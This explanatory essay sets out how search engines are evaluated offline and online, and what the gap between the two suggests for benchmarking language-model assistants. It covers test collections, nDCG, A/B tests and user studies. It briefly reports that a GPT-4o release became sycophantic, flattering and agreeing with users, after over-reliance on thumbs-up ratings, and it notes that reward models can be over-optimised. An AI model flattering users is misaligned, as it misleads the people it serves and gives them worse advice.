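# What search evaluation's offline–online gap teaches about evaluating language models and assistants

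## How search engines and chat assistants are evaluated

A search engine takes a few words from a person and returns a ranked list of documents. Since the 1960s, researchers in information retrieval, the field behind these systems, have worked to find out whether one search system is better than another. They do this in two ways. Offline evaluation scores a system on a fixed set of inputs, without live users. Online evaluation measures a system by what real users do or say while using it. The two methods sometimes disagree about which system is better, and the extent of their disagreement is called the offline–online gap.

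Companies that build chat assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, now test them in much the same ways as search engines are tested, on fixed sets of questions and on the public. Nobody can directly measure how well a search or a conversation served the user, so companies in both fields measure a proxy, something that stands in for it. This raises the question of when a better score on the proxy means a better experience for the user.

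### The test collection

Offline evaluation of search began when the librarian Cyril Cleverdon and his colleagues at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, built a collection of 1,400 documents and 225 requests. Voorhees (2007), in *TREC*, describes how this work led to the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual exercise that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since the early 1990s. TREC's standard collections hold 800,000 to 1 million documents and 50 queries.

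A test collection consists of documents, queries, and relevance judgments, which record the documents that a system ought to return for each query. To build one, the organisers first release the documents and queries to research groups. Each group runs its own search system and sends back a ranked list of documents for every query. Human judges then decide which documents are relevant, but they cannot read a million documents for each of fifty queries. Judging a random sample would not help either, because relevant documents are so rare that a sample of any manageable size would contain almost none.

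Organisers use pooling to avoid having to judge every document for every query. For each query, they take the top 100 or so documents from every group's list, merge them and drop the duplicates. The judges read only this pool, and every document outside it counts as not relevant. Search systems put the documents most likely to be relevant first, so a good number of different systems will together find enough of the relevant ones for a fair comparison. A program then scores each list against the judgments. Anyone who later invents a new ranking method can run it on the same documents and queries and get a score without hiring a judge, which is a large part of why the format has lasted.

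Judging is expensive. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, estimates that a typical TREC track, which is one search task in the year's programme, takes about six contractors two to four weeks to judge. *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (2026) still describes pooling as the standard method and as laborious. *NeuCLIRBench* (2025), a recent collection for searching across languages, shows the care involved. The people who wrote the queries also judged the documents, in the documents' original language. The pool included at least the top 20 documents from every list that a team submitted, because the main score counts only the top 20.

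Judges disagree about what is relevant, sometimes widely. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested whether this matters by scoring the same systems with different sets of judgments, and found that the systems ranked in nearly the same order. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) treats such findings as the reason test collections can be reused. The findings show that one judge can replace another, but agreement among judges cannot show whether judges as a group want what searchers want.

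The method also relies on a simplified picture of searching. Soboroff lists the assumptions inherited from Cranfield: the documents and the needs stay fixed, relevance means being on the right topic, one query gets one list, the judgments represent the user population, and a document's relevance does not depend on any other document. The last assumption is plainly false, because someone who has just read a good page gets little from a second page that repeats it, yet the repeat scores as well as the original. Over the years, TREC organisers have designed tracks that relax several of these assumptions.

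### nDCG, worked for one query

The simplest scores are precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that the system retrieved. Neither takes account of order within the part of the list under inspection, and both need a yes-or-no judgment. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*, proposed measures for graded judgments that give less credit to documents lower down. The one in widest use is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. In its usual form, if $g_i$ is the grade of the document at rank $i$ and the list has $k$ places,

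$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \mathrm{nDCG}=\frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best possible order}}$$

Suppose someone searches for "red wine stain carpet", and judges have graded four pages from 0 to 3: step-by-step instructions for carpets (3), a general guide to stains (2), a forum thread with one useful reply (1), and a wine shop (0). System A ranks the instructions first, then the wine shop, the thread and the guide. System B ranks the guide first, then the instructions, the thread and the wine shop.

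| Rank | Divide grade by | System A | System B | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 → 3.00 | 2 → 2.00 | 3 → 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.585 | 0 → 0.00 | 3 → 1.89 | 2 → 1.26 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 → 0.50 | 1 → 0.50 | 1 → 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.322 | 2 → 0.86 | 0 → 0.00 | 0 → 0.00 |
| DCG | | 4.36 | 4.39 | 4.76 |
| nDCG | | 0.916 | 0.922 | 1 |

System B wins narrowly. But web search companies often use another version of the formula, which replaces the grade $g$ with $2^g-1$, so that grades of 3, 2, 1 and 0 become gains of 7, 3, 1 and 0. With that version, System A wins clearly, by 0.936 to 0.843. The judgments and rankings are the same in both cases, but the results differ because of how much more an excellent page counts than a good one, which arithmetic can't determine. System A is better for a person who opens only one result, while System B is probably better for a person who reads two.

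Researchers average the score over all queries in the collection and call it nDCG@20 when they count only the top 20 results.

### Online evaluation and the A/B test

A judge cannot always tell what a searcher wants. Craswell and Radlinski, in *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing*, give the example of the query "florida songs", which might come from someone looking for songs about Florida or from a fan of the rapper Flo Rida, and only the searcher knows which. But judges can also catch problems that searchers' behavior may not show. If two pages have the same information but one is full of advertisements and pop-up windows, a trained judge will notice the difference, while a searcher who lands on the cluttered page may still find the answer and behave much like a satisfied one. Hofmann, Li and Radlinski, in *Online Evaluation for Information Retrieval*, similarly note that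 offline results may be easier to interpret but are often less realistic.

Online evaluation relies mostly on users' behaviour. Engineers record which results people click, how long they take to click, whether they rephrase the query or give up, and whether they come back the next day or the next week. Engineers sometimes also ask users for a rating. All of these signals are ambiguous. For example, a search that ends without a click may have failed, or the user may have read the answer on the results page.

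To compare two versions of a system, engineers run an A/B test. They randomly assign users to the current system (the control group) or the changed one (the treatment group), then compare the groups on some measure. Random assignment makes the comparison fair. If people chose the new version for themselves, the treatment group would have more enthusiasts, and any difference might come from the people instead of the change. With random assignment, the groups differ only by the change and by chance, and engineers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

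Jeunen (2025), in *t-Testing the Waters*, sets out the standard calculation. Take the average outcome in each group, $\mu_T$ and $\mu_C$, the variance of the outcome, $\sigma^2$, and the number of users, $n$. The estimated effect, with its 95 per cent confidence interval, is

$$(\mu_T-\mu_C)\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{n_T}+\frac{\sigma_C^2}{n_C}}$$

Over many experiments, a 95 per cent confidence interval should contain the true effect 95 times in 100. In an invented example, 41.0 per cent of 100,000 control users click on a result, compared with 41.5 per cent of 100,000 treatment users. The difference is half a percentage point, with an interval from about 0.07 to 0.93 points. Because the interval excludes zero, the engineers would call the effect statistically significant. With 10,000 users in each group, the same difference would have an interval from about −0.9 to 1.9 points, and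 they could not tell whether the change had helped or hurt.

The formula assumes that the averages follow a bell curve, but even a large sample may not be large enough to guarantee this. Jeunen checked the assumption with A/A tests, in which both groups get the same system, so any apparent effect is a false alarm. He used a log of about 2 million users and 50 types of event, and split the users at random 5,000 times for each type. Most types fit the theory, but several did not, even with about a million users in each group. Rare events tended to fit it less well, as did events where a few heavy users supply much of the total.

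Search companies run both kinds of evaluation on a large scale. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* reports that in 2023 the company ran 719,326 search quality tests with paid raters, 124,942 side-by-side comparisons in which raters chose between two sets of results, and 16,871 experiments on live traffic, which usually began with 0.1 per cent of people. This testing led to 4,781 launches. Interleaving is a faster live method that merges two rankings into one result list and credits each click to the ranking that supplied the result.

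### The counterparts for assistants

For assistants, the closest equivalent to a test collection is a static benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, such as exam questions with an answer key or programming tasks with tests that the code must pass. However, a search engine returns documents that already exist, so one judgment of a document can be reused for every system that retrieves it, whereas an assistant writes a new answer each time, which no stored judgment covers. Benchmark designers can either limit themselves to questions whose answers a program can check, which excludes most of what people ask assistants for, or find someone to grade every new answer.

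Increasingly, the grading is done by an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of a search system or of another model. For search, the developer gives the judge a query and a document and asks whether the document is relevant. For an assistant, the developer gives it a question with either one answer to grade or two to choose between. A reward model also grades answers, but developers train it on many cases in which people chose between two answers, so that it learns to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers can use these predictions to score an assistant. They also use them to train it, and each round of training shifts the assistant towards answers with a higher predicted score. Search engineers do something similar when they tune a ranking system to raise nDCG. In both cases, developers are optimising a proxy for quality, which creates a risk of over-optimisation,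 where the proxy keeps rising while quality stalls or falls.

Two further kinds of evaluation involve real people. An arena is a public site where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models. A company can also run a live test of a new version of its assistant, which is an A/B test that compares models instead of rankings. The company gives the update to some users and compares their ratings, messages sent or days active with those of the rest.

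| In search | For assistants | Where the verdict comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Test collection | Static benchmark | Judgments or a scoring rule, fixed beforehand |
| Paid relevance judge | LLM judge | A third party with no need of the answer |
| nDCG as a training target | Reward model | A formula or model built on earlier human choices |
| Side-by-side comparison, interleaving | Arena vote | People choosing between two systems |
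| A/B test of a ranking change | Live test of a model update | Users going about their own business |

The pairing of offline and online evaluation is loosest for long conversations. In *Conversational Agents*, a manifesto from a 2024 workshop of 22 specialists, Bauer, Chen and colleagues complain that evaluators still make a single static assessment, even though a user's beliefs and wishes change during the conversation. They call for a series of probes along the way and insist that any criterion concerning the user's experience requires actual users.

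### Validity

Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) define terms for judging how meaningful a score is in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*. Most of them work at Microsoft, and they draw on experience with both search engines and conversational agents. A system's actual effectiveness is how far it achieves a specified target, such as helping a searcher finish a task, and its apparent effectiveness is its score. An evaluation is valid to the degree that it agrees with the target.

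Two gaps follow from this. The first is between the system and the evaluation, and the score measures it. Thomas and colleagues observe that much research addresses only this gap, by picking a baseline and a metric and showing a higher number. The second is between the evaluation and the target. It is much harder to measure and has received relatively little work, and it matters more as systems improve. If a system scores 100 per cent and still serves its users badly, researchers have to change the evaluation, because further work on the score is useless.

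Construct validity is whether a measure captures the quality its designers say it does. Predictive validity is whether it forecasts the outcome it should, for example whether the ranking with the higher nDCG wins the A/B test. A measure can have one without the other. A Latin exam might predict success at law school quite well without measuring any legal skill, but it would stop doing so once applicants began cramming Latin.

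Thomas and colleagues offer six principles for anyone who builds or relies on an evaluation:

1. Define the target. "Relevance" and "satisfaction" cover many different things, and users can be satisfied with wrong answers. It often helps to begin with examples of bad results.
2. Check that the measure fits the theory behind it. Under one proposed axiom, for instance, adding more results to the end of a list should never lower the score.
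3. Check reliability, by repeating the evaluation or drawing new samples. At Bing, the results of A/B tests differed by 20 per cent depending on whether analysts aggregated by interaction, by session or by person.
4. Compare the measure with others that claim to capture the same thing (concurrent validity). Agreement is weak evidence, though. A relevance score and a count of clicks may agree because both go up when the query words appear in a page's title.
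5. Test predictive validity, either against the assessments of people who had the need themselves or by breaking something on purpose. Microsoft's teams have degraded spelling correction in web search and removed sources from conversational answers, to see whether their measures registered the damage.
6. Read individual cases, and expect some error to remain. Judges shown near-identical documents for the same need agree with themselves only 76 to 85 per cent of the time.

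The fifth principle depends on what Thomas and colleagues call gold assessments, which come from a person with a real need and knowledge of the subject. They admit that gold assessments are not guaranteed to be valid. A thumbs-up from a user of OpenAI's GPT-4o was gold because the user had a real purpose, but it was a poor measure of what OpenAI wanted from the model. Heavy reliance on these ratings contributed to the release of a sycophantic version, which flattered and agreed with users at the expense of good advice. Thomas and colleagues recommend using several measures that are likely to fail in different ways, and trusting an improvement more when most of them rise together. The information retrieval researcher Justin Zobel has argued that the gap between what proxies measure and what people value can never close. Thomas and colleagues accept this as a reasonable hypothesis, and ask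 instead how small a gap is small enough and how anyone would measure it.

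## What search research found when it compared test scores with people

Anyone who scores two search systems on a test collection is predicting that people will do better with the higher-scoring system, or at least prefer it. In the early decades, almost nobody tested this prediction. Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010), in *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?*, find this surprising, since test collections are meant to simulate users. From about 2000, several research groups tested the prediction and got conflicting results.

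### Better scores without better searching

Most of these groups scored systems by average precision. For one query, this is the precision at each relevant document in the ranked list, averaged over all the relevant documents, with zero for any that the system missed. If a query has two relevant documents and a system ranks them first and fourth, precision is 1 at the first and 2/4 at the fourth, so average precision is 0.75. Researchers call the mean over many queries mean average precision, or MAP.

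Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000), in *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, first looked for a change that produced a large gain offline, and found one in the formula that decides how much each word counts towards a document's score. On 14 topics from earlier TREC years, replacing a standard formula with a newer one called Okapi raised average precision from 0.213 to 0.385, a gain of 81 per cent. They then gave both versions the same interface and recruited 12 librarians and 12 graduate students. Each person searched an archive of the *Financial Times* on six new topics, three with each version. They had up to 20 minutes per topic to find as many different instances of something as possible, such as countries that import Cuban sugar.

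People found 33 per cent of the known instances with the old formula and 39 per cent with Okapi. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.226, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 23 times in 100). The whole difference came from the Cuban sugar topic, which had only 16 relevant documents. On the topic about falling birth rates, Okapi more than quadrupled average precision, but people did no better with it.

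Hersh and colleagues concluded that offline tests and tests with users give different results, though they cautioned that they had tried only one kind of task and six queries. One of their own checks weakens the conclusion further. When they scored both formulas offline on the six new topics, Okapi's advantage shrank to 17.6 per cent, close to the 18.2 per cent gain in what people found. The offline score therefore predicted the size of the average improvement fairly well, and the experiment was too small to distinguish an improvement of that size from chance. The mismatch on individual topics is better evidence of a gap than the averages are.

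Turpin and Hersh tried again in 2001 with a question-answering task. According to the summary by Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues in *The Good and the Bad System*, 24 people used two systems with MAP of 0.27 and 0.35, and those with the higher-scoring system did not answer significantly more questions.

In *User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks*, Turpin and Scholer (2006) were not surprised that a measure of ranking quality failed to predict performance on these two tasks, because both were fairly complicated. They tested simpler tasks, using result lists built with MAP set at levels from 0.55 to 0.95 instead of results from real systems. Thirty people searched on 50 topics. The time they took to find one relevant document had no significant relationship with MAP, and the number of relevant documents they found in five minutes rose only slightly as MAP rose.

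The result for finding a single document is weaker evidence against average precision than it seems. Average precision depends on how many of the relevant documents a system finds and how high it ranks them, while a person who needs one document can stop at the first good result. Even the worst of these lists scored well above the best system in Hersh and colleagues' experiment, so most of them probably had something useful near the top.

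A 2005 experiment by Allan, Carterette and Lewis suggests that better search results help people more at some levels of quality than at others. They gave 33 people artificial lists of results that ranged from 0.50 to 0.98 on a score related to average precision. People found significantly more correct facts as the score rose from 0.50 to 0.80 and from 0.90 to 0.98, but not from 0.80 to 0.90.

### Searchers who compensate

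In *User Adaptation*, Smith and Kantor proposed that people succeed with poor search engines because they change how they search. In 2008 they had 36 people search on 12 topics each, using a modified version of Google. During the middle four topics, a third of the participants saw results starting from Google's 300th, presented as the top 20. Another third saw lists that mostly started from the 300th result, but a few started from the 120th or the first. The rest saw the normal results. Smith and Kantor paid everyone $15 and promised another $40 to whoever found the most good sources and the fewest bad ones.

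People with degraded results found about as many good sources as the control group, in about the same time. Those whose results were consistently bad typed more queries per minute. Both groups with degraded results marked a larger share of the good sources that appeared on their screens than the control group did. But among the sources that people with consistently bad results marked as good, the share that were actually bad was 22 percentage points higher than in the control group.

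"About as many" also leaves out a possible loss. People with consistently bad results found 0.6 fewer good sources per topic than the control group, in an experiment where the average was only 1.7. The standard error was 0.4, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight gain to a loss of 1.4 sources. Smith and Kantor also caution that people with plenty of good results may have picked a few and stopped. Their figures give this some support, since more than half of the difference in how many good sources people spotted came from the control group, which marked a smaller share than it had on earlier topics.

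Even with these doubts, it is striking that people achieved about as much when they were given results from the 300th place. The difference was easier to see in how hard they worked. Smith and Kantor report the same pattern in the 2001 question-answering experiment, where people using the weaker system answered as many questions correctly but entered three times as many queries.

### Scores that did predict what people did or preferred

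Al-Maskari and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had blurred the comparison, because a system that is better on average is often worse on a particular topic. They put three search engines behind one interface. For each of 56 TREC topics, they used the engine with the highest average precision as the good system and the one with the lowest as the bad system. They gave 56 students seven minutes per topic to save as many relevant documents as they could.

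This time students did better with the higher-scoring system. They saved 3.4 relevant documents per topic with it, compared with 2.2 with the lower-scoring one. They also found their first relevant document sooner, typed fewer queries and were slightly more satisfied. Al-Maskari and colleagues then sorted the topics into four groups of 14 by the size of the gap in average precision between the two systems.

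| Gap between systems | Average precision, bad and good | Relevant documents saved, bad and good | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0.05 and 0.47 | 3.16 and 5.00 | Yes |
| Second largest | 0.04 and 0.19 | 2.18 and 4.08 | Yes |
| Third largest | 0.07 and 0.12 | 1.87 and 2.49 | Borderline |
| Smallest | 0.02 and 0.03 | 1.61 and 1.98 | No |

The students' advantage shrank as the gap in the scores narrowed, as one would expect if the scores measured something real. But the comparison is partly circular, because the same relevance judgments went into both the score and the outcome. Al-Maskari and colleagues counted a saved document only if TREC's judges had also called it relevant. When they counted everything the students saved, students still saved more documents with the good system (5.3, against 4.0 with the other), but the difference was less consistent in smaller groups of topics.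 Average precision had almost no correlation with the students' satisfaction (0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

Sanderson and colleagues asked people which search results they preferred, rather than measuring how well they performed with them. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them two lists of ten results side by side, with a description of what the searcher wanted. The lists came from 19 sets of results that research groups had submitted to TREC. To catch careless workers, one pair in every five included a list of results for an unrelated topic. The study excluded the 46 of 342 workers who failed one of these checks, leaving 296. It cost just under $60.

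The test was hard because Sanderson and colleagues chose pairs of lists with the same number of relevant documents in the top ten for the topic as a whole, then asked about one specific need within the topic at a time. Across 247 comparisons, the workers preferred the list with the higher nDCG 65 per cent of the time and the other list 27 per cent of the time, and were evenly split on the rest. They agreed with nDCG 72 per cent of the time when one list had nothing relevant to the need, and 58 per cent when both lists had something. When both did, counting the relevant results in each list was nearly useless, with 49 per cent agreement and 42 per cent disagreement. Evidently people cared where in the list the relevant results appeared, which nDCG takes into account, unlike a count.

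Many workers also explained their choices. They often cited relevance or position, but some mentioned a particular website they had hoped to see, results that were easier to read, a more trustworthy source, or fewer advertisements and duplicates. A standard nDCG score based on topical relevance does not account for most of these reasons.

A preference test can detect differences that tests of performance missed because people can see differences in quality that do not stop them from finishing a task. In a 2006 experiment cited by Sanderson and colleagues, people saw Google's top ten results beside its results from 21st to 30th place, and clearly preferred the top ten. The participants in Smith and Kantor's experiment coped with results much worse than those in the lower-ranked list. Methods that compare two rankings by users' clicks on a merged list rely on the same ability to see differences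 in quality. But, as Sanderson and colleagues admit, a preference between two lists does not show that either one would leave the searcher more satisfied or more successful.

### The same systems, judged live and afterwards

TREC's organisers got a more direct comparison in 2016, when they evaluated the same systems both ways. The systems watched Twitter for ten days and sent notifications about subjects such as a developing news event. Roegiest, Tan and Lin, in *Online In-Situ Interleaved Evaluation of Real-Time Push Notification Systems*, describe the results for 41 systems. Thirteen people, mostly students, received the notifications on their own phones while going about their day, and made 12,115 judgments. They could mark each message as relevant, redundant or not relevant. If $R$, $D$ and $N$ are the numbers of each, then two simple scores for a system are

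$$\text{online precision}=\frac{R}{R+D+N},\qquad \text{online utility}=R-D-N$$

After the ten days, professional assessors at NIST judged a pool of the messages and grouped those that said the same thing, so that a system got credit only once for each piece of news. The organisers computed several offline scores from these judgments. Expected gain is roughly the average value of a message, so it resembles precision. Gain minus pain is the total value of the messages minus a penalty for each irrelevant one, so it resembles utility.

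| | Expected gain (offline) | Gain minus pain (offline) |
|---|---|---|
| Online precision | Moderate correlation | Almost none |
| Online utility | Weak at best | Strong correlation |

Whether an offline score matched an online one depended mostly on whether both accounted for how many messages a system sent. Suppose one system sends 100 messages and another sends 1,000, and 40 per cent of each system's messages are relevant. Both have a precision of 0.4, but the first has a utility (relevant messages minus irrelevant ones) of −20 and the second −200. Most of the real systems had a precision below 0.5, so the more they sent, the lower their utility. Online precision and online utility had almost no correlation with each other, even though they came from the same people's judgments of the same messages. Much of the apparent disagreement between offline and online evaluation here therefore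 comes from using metrics that count different things.

Roegiest and colleagues also found that two of the offline scores mainly rewarded systems for sending more messages. A system got no credit for staying silent on a day with nothing to report, so sending another message never lowered its score. They recommended dropping both scores from future evaluations. They still could not say how many good messages a person would want before tiring of them.

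The strong match between utility scores is impressive, given how different the judges' circumstances were. But two of the thirteen users supplied 59 per cent of the judgments, and the users chose their subjects from a list the organisers had written.

When a query is vague, Bing sometimes shows a clarifying question with a few answers to click on. A later study, *Online and Offline Evaluation in Search Clarification* (Tavakoli, Trippas and colleagues, 2023), compared paid workers' ratings of these questions with how often ordinary Bing users engaged with them. The ratings were good at picking out the question that users engaged with most. The match was closer for questions that Bing had shown more often, where the engagement figures were more reliable. Some of the gap between offline and online results may therefore be noise in the engagement figures.

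### Cases in which the target was wrong

The most serious mistakes in this record came from unrepresentative tests, not from noise. In the early years of TREC's Web Track, several teams tried adding data on which pages link to which others. They concluded that it was at best no help and probably made results worse. Thomas and colleagues point out that hyperlinks are extremely helpful in web search. The tasks and the definition of relevance that TREC used at the time did not represent what people do on the web.

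Links are good at showing which page is the official or best-known one. Suppose someone searches for an airline by name. If judges accept any page on the right topic, an essay about the airline's history counts as much as its booking site, so a system doesn't score higher for using the thousands of links to the booking site. Even with careful judges and correct arithmetic, the test would lead a search company to undervalue one of its best sources of information.

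Offline scores have also failed to reflect progress. Thomas and colleagues have no doubt that search improved over the two decades before 2009, yet some researchers had reported that scores on certain metrics were not rising overall.

Netflix made a comparable mistake with live data. According to Thomas and colleagues, the company optimised its recommendations for clicks, but this did not achieve its real goal of keeping subscribers. The clicks came from real customers but were a poor proxy, like the thumbs-up ratings of GPT-4o.

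Offline and live evaluations sometimes lead to opposite conclusions. In a study of news recommendation that Tavakoli and colleagues review, recommending the most popular stories was a winning strategy offline and the worst strategy with live readers.

### Why scores and people disagreed

Four causes account for most of these disagreements. They differ in whether the offline score was actually wrong.

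Test scores can be misleading when the tasks are unrepresentative. The Web Track is the clearest case, but the wording of queries can cause the same problem. A test collection usually has one query for each topic, while people phrase the same need in many ways. Thomas and colleagues cite one experiment in which TREC's standard queries and queries written by crowd workers on the same topics led to different conclusions about systems. In another, the wording of the query affected scores more than the choice of topic or system did. A measure can also be unrepresentative, as average precision is for someone who wants a single document.

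Judges who lack the user's need can make the score wrong too. Thomas and colleagues rank judges as gold, silver or bronze. Gold judges have the need themselves, silver judges only know the subject, and bronze judges have neither advantage. Many influential collections rely on silver or bronze judges because gold ones are too expensive at scale. The laboratory experiments reveal little about how much this matters, because Hersh and colleagues, Smith and Kantor, Al-Maskari and colleagues, and Sanderson and colleagues all told their participants what to search for. The participants therefore lacked a real need, just as the judges did, which may have made scores and people agree more than they would have outside the laboratory.

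Even when the person who needs the information judges relevance, their judgments may not show whether the search satisfied them, because people want more than relevance. Sanderson and colleagues describe a 1977 survey of about 900 users of MEDLINE, a database of medical research. Nearly 18 per cent were dissatisfied with their results even though they said the search had returned many relevant documents.

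When users compensate for a poor search system, its test score may be accurate even if the measure of success doesn't show the problem. Users make more queries and read more closely, which a researcher who records only whether they finished the task will miss. Laboratory experiments probably exaggerate how much people compensate. Smith and Kantor's participants were competing for a prize and had a task to complete, whereas someone searching at home can give up or try a different search engine.

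Finally, some differences are too small for people to notice, or too small for the study to detect. A result of "no significant difference" does not distinguish between the two. Al-Maskari and colleagues think many earlier experiments failed to find an effect because people vary so much in experience and in what they consider relevant. With 24 searchers and six topics, that variation can easily hide a real gain of nearly a fifth. A live test with hundreds of thousands of users could detect a far smaller gain, though one that small might not matter much to any one user.

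### When offline scores were trustworthy

Offline scores were most reliable when two systems differed a lot, especially when one found something useful and the other found nothing. They were also more reliable when the measure matched how people used the results. For example, a measure for people scanning a page of links should give more weight to the top of the list, while a measure for people receiving notifications should count the unwanted ones.

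The format of the results also mattered. Tavakoli and colleagues describe a study by Chen and colleagues that compared a range of measures with searchers' reported satisfaction. On traditional pages of ten links, offline scores that emphasised the top results were strongly correlated with satisfaction. On pages that mixed in other kinds of results, such as images or news, measures based on users' behaviour did better. Test collections were designed for ranked lists, and their scores were less informative on these mixed pages.

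None of this helps if the queries or the definition of relevance are wrong. Averaging over more queries reduces random error, but it would not have helped the Web Track teams, because every query had the same fault. Only checking the collection against what people actually search for could have protected them.

How far to trust a score also depends on what it is supposed to predict. A modest offline gain was fair evidence that people would prefer the new results when they saw both lists, but poor evidence that they would find more relevant documents with them. In the comparisons by Sanderson and colleagues where the gap in nDCG was below average, workers still preferred the higher-scoring list 62 per cent of the time and the other list 28 per cent of the time. In the experiment by Al-Maskari and colleagues, students did not save significantly more relevant documents with the good system once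 its advantage in average precision fell to about 30 per cent.

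## Static benchmarks compared with what people get from language models

A static benchmark score, like a score on a test collection, implies that people should get better help from the higher-scoring system. The easiest way to test this is to see whether people prefer the models that score higher on benchmarks. A better test is to send identical prompts to the bare model and to the product the public uses. The best evidence comes from experiments that measure how well people do a task when given a model to work with.

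### Four models and 160 benchmarks

In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) scored four versions of Meta's Llama 2 chat model on 160 benchmarks. The versions ranged in size from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers also paid 2,104 people to compare each version's answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people judged each pair of answers.

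Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with people's preferences. But on safety prompts, and on prompts designed to provoke harmful or dishonest answers, people tended to prefer the models with lower benchmark scores. For help with language and for open-ended factual questions, most benchmarks did not correlate with preferences. Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted a formula to three of the models and used it to predict people's ratings of the fourth, and the predictions were mostly close.

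Four models are too few to show much, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a benchmark that produced random numbers would have a one in 24 chance of exactly matching people's ranking. Among 160 such benchmarks, six or seven would match it on average. The analysis also found that three underlying dimensions explained the pattern of correlations, but three is the most that data from four models can produce.

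A bigger problem is that all four models came from one family and differed mainly in size. Larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so benchmark scores and preferences would rise together even if a benchmark measured nothing that users care about. The study is fair evidence that benchmarks detect large differences in general ability, and offline scores for search were also most reliable when differences were large. But the study offers little help in choosing between two similar models from different companies.

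### The same prompt in a real account

Benchmark testers usually query a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets software send a prompt and collect the reply. Each question starts without context from earlier exchanges.

ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are products with a model inside them. Before passing a user's question to the model, the product may add the company's own instructions, stored facts about the user and parts of earlier conversations. The model computes its reply from all of this text, so it may receive different prompts from two people who type the same words. A user who mentioned last month that she is a vegetarian, for example, may get different restaurant suggestions. The model also chooses its words partly at random, and the added text changes how probable each word is, so an answer that was very unlikely without that text can become fairly common.

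*The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compares the replies that 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users received with replies from the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API. The users pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and copied the replies into a survey. Wang, Ho and Koyejo sent the same prompts through the API many times.

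Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations. When the prompt asked for companies, the API replies included Tesla 93 per cent of the time and Patagonia 91 per cent. Replies in users' own accounts included them 35 and 37 per cent of the time. The greater variety in users' accounts may be an improvement, since people want different things, but it is harder to defend on an exam question. Users also got more varied answers than the API gave to two prompts from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For one of these prompts, all four possible answers appeared among users' replies.

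This part of the study cannot show how much accuracy users lose on average, because it included only four benchmark questions and Wang, Ho and Koyejo chose ones on which the models' answers already varied. To cover more questions, they simulated ten users by adding either a past conversation or a description of a person to each prompt, then ran 514 MMLU questions for each simulated user. Scores varied more between simulated users than between ordinary runs, and Gemini scored lower for every simulated user than in any ordinary run. The variation was comparable to the 3.7 points that separated first place from fifth on a public MMLU leaderboard, where the top two models were 0.6 points apart. However, they picked the past conversations at random from a public collection, and a product that adds only relevant memories might change the answers less.

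Products and APIs differ in more than personalisation. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two with memory and chat history turned off. Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, through both the API and the chat website, within seconds of each other. All seven systems scored lower on the website, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Some of what Wang, Ho and Koyejo attribute to personalisation may therefore have other causes.

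The order of the systems changed too. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by five points through the API but finished slightly behind it on the website. Across the nine benchmarks, the average correlation between the API and website rankings was 0.52. When models score within a few points of each other, their order on a benchmark predicts very little about their order in use. The correlation was only 0.11 on MMLU, where all seven systems scored between about 92 and 96 per cent, compared with 0.96 on a benchmark where scores ranged from about 12 to 63 per cent.

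Wang, Baumann and colleagues tried to reproduce the websites' results through the API. When they added publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden instructions, the API's answers became about as inconsistent as the websites', but the average gap in accuracy only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4 (counting gaps in either direction). They could not confirm that the websites ran the same versions of the models as the API. If the versions differed, that alone might explain the gap. Either way, the published score was measured on something other than what subscribers use.

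### When people write their own prompts

These comparisons used the benchmark's wording, which real users would not have used. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) let people put the questions to a chatbot in their own words. They chose 396 MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, and recruited 650 people online for the main study. Each person answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Participants earned $5, plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

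Each model also answered every question 50 times by itself, in two formats. In the usual benchmark format, it had to reply with a single letter. In the other, it received the question and the answer options and could reply freely, as in a chat. On average, the letter-only score differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 percentage points, and the free-reply score differed by 10. So roughly half of the apparent gap between the benchmark and real use came from requiring a one-letter answer rather than from people's involvement.

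The rest of the gap depended on the model. In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. People with Llama did about as well as Llama alone. When the models replied freely without a user, GPT-4o beat Llama by an average of 25 points. Its lead fell to 9 points when people took their questions straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when they tried each question themselves first. GPT-4o was the better model in every case, but its lead on the benchmark was three to five times its lead with users.

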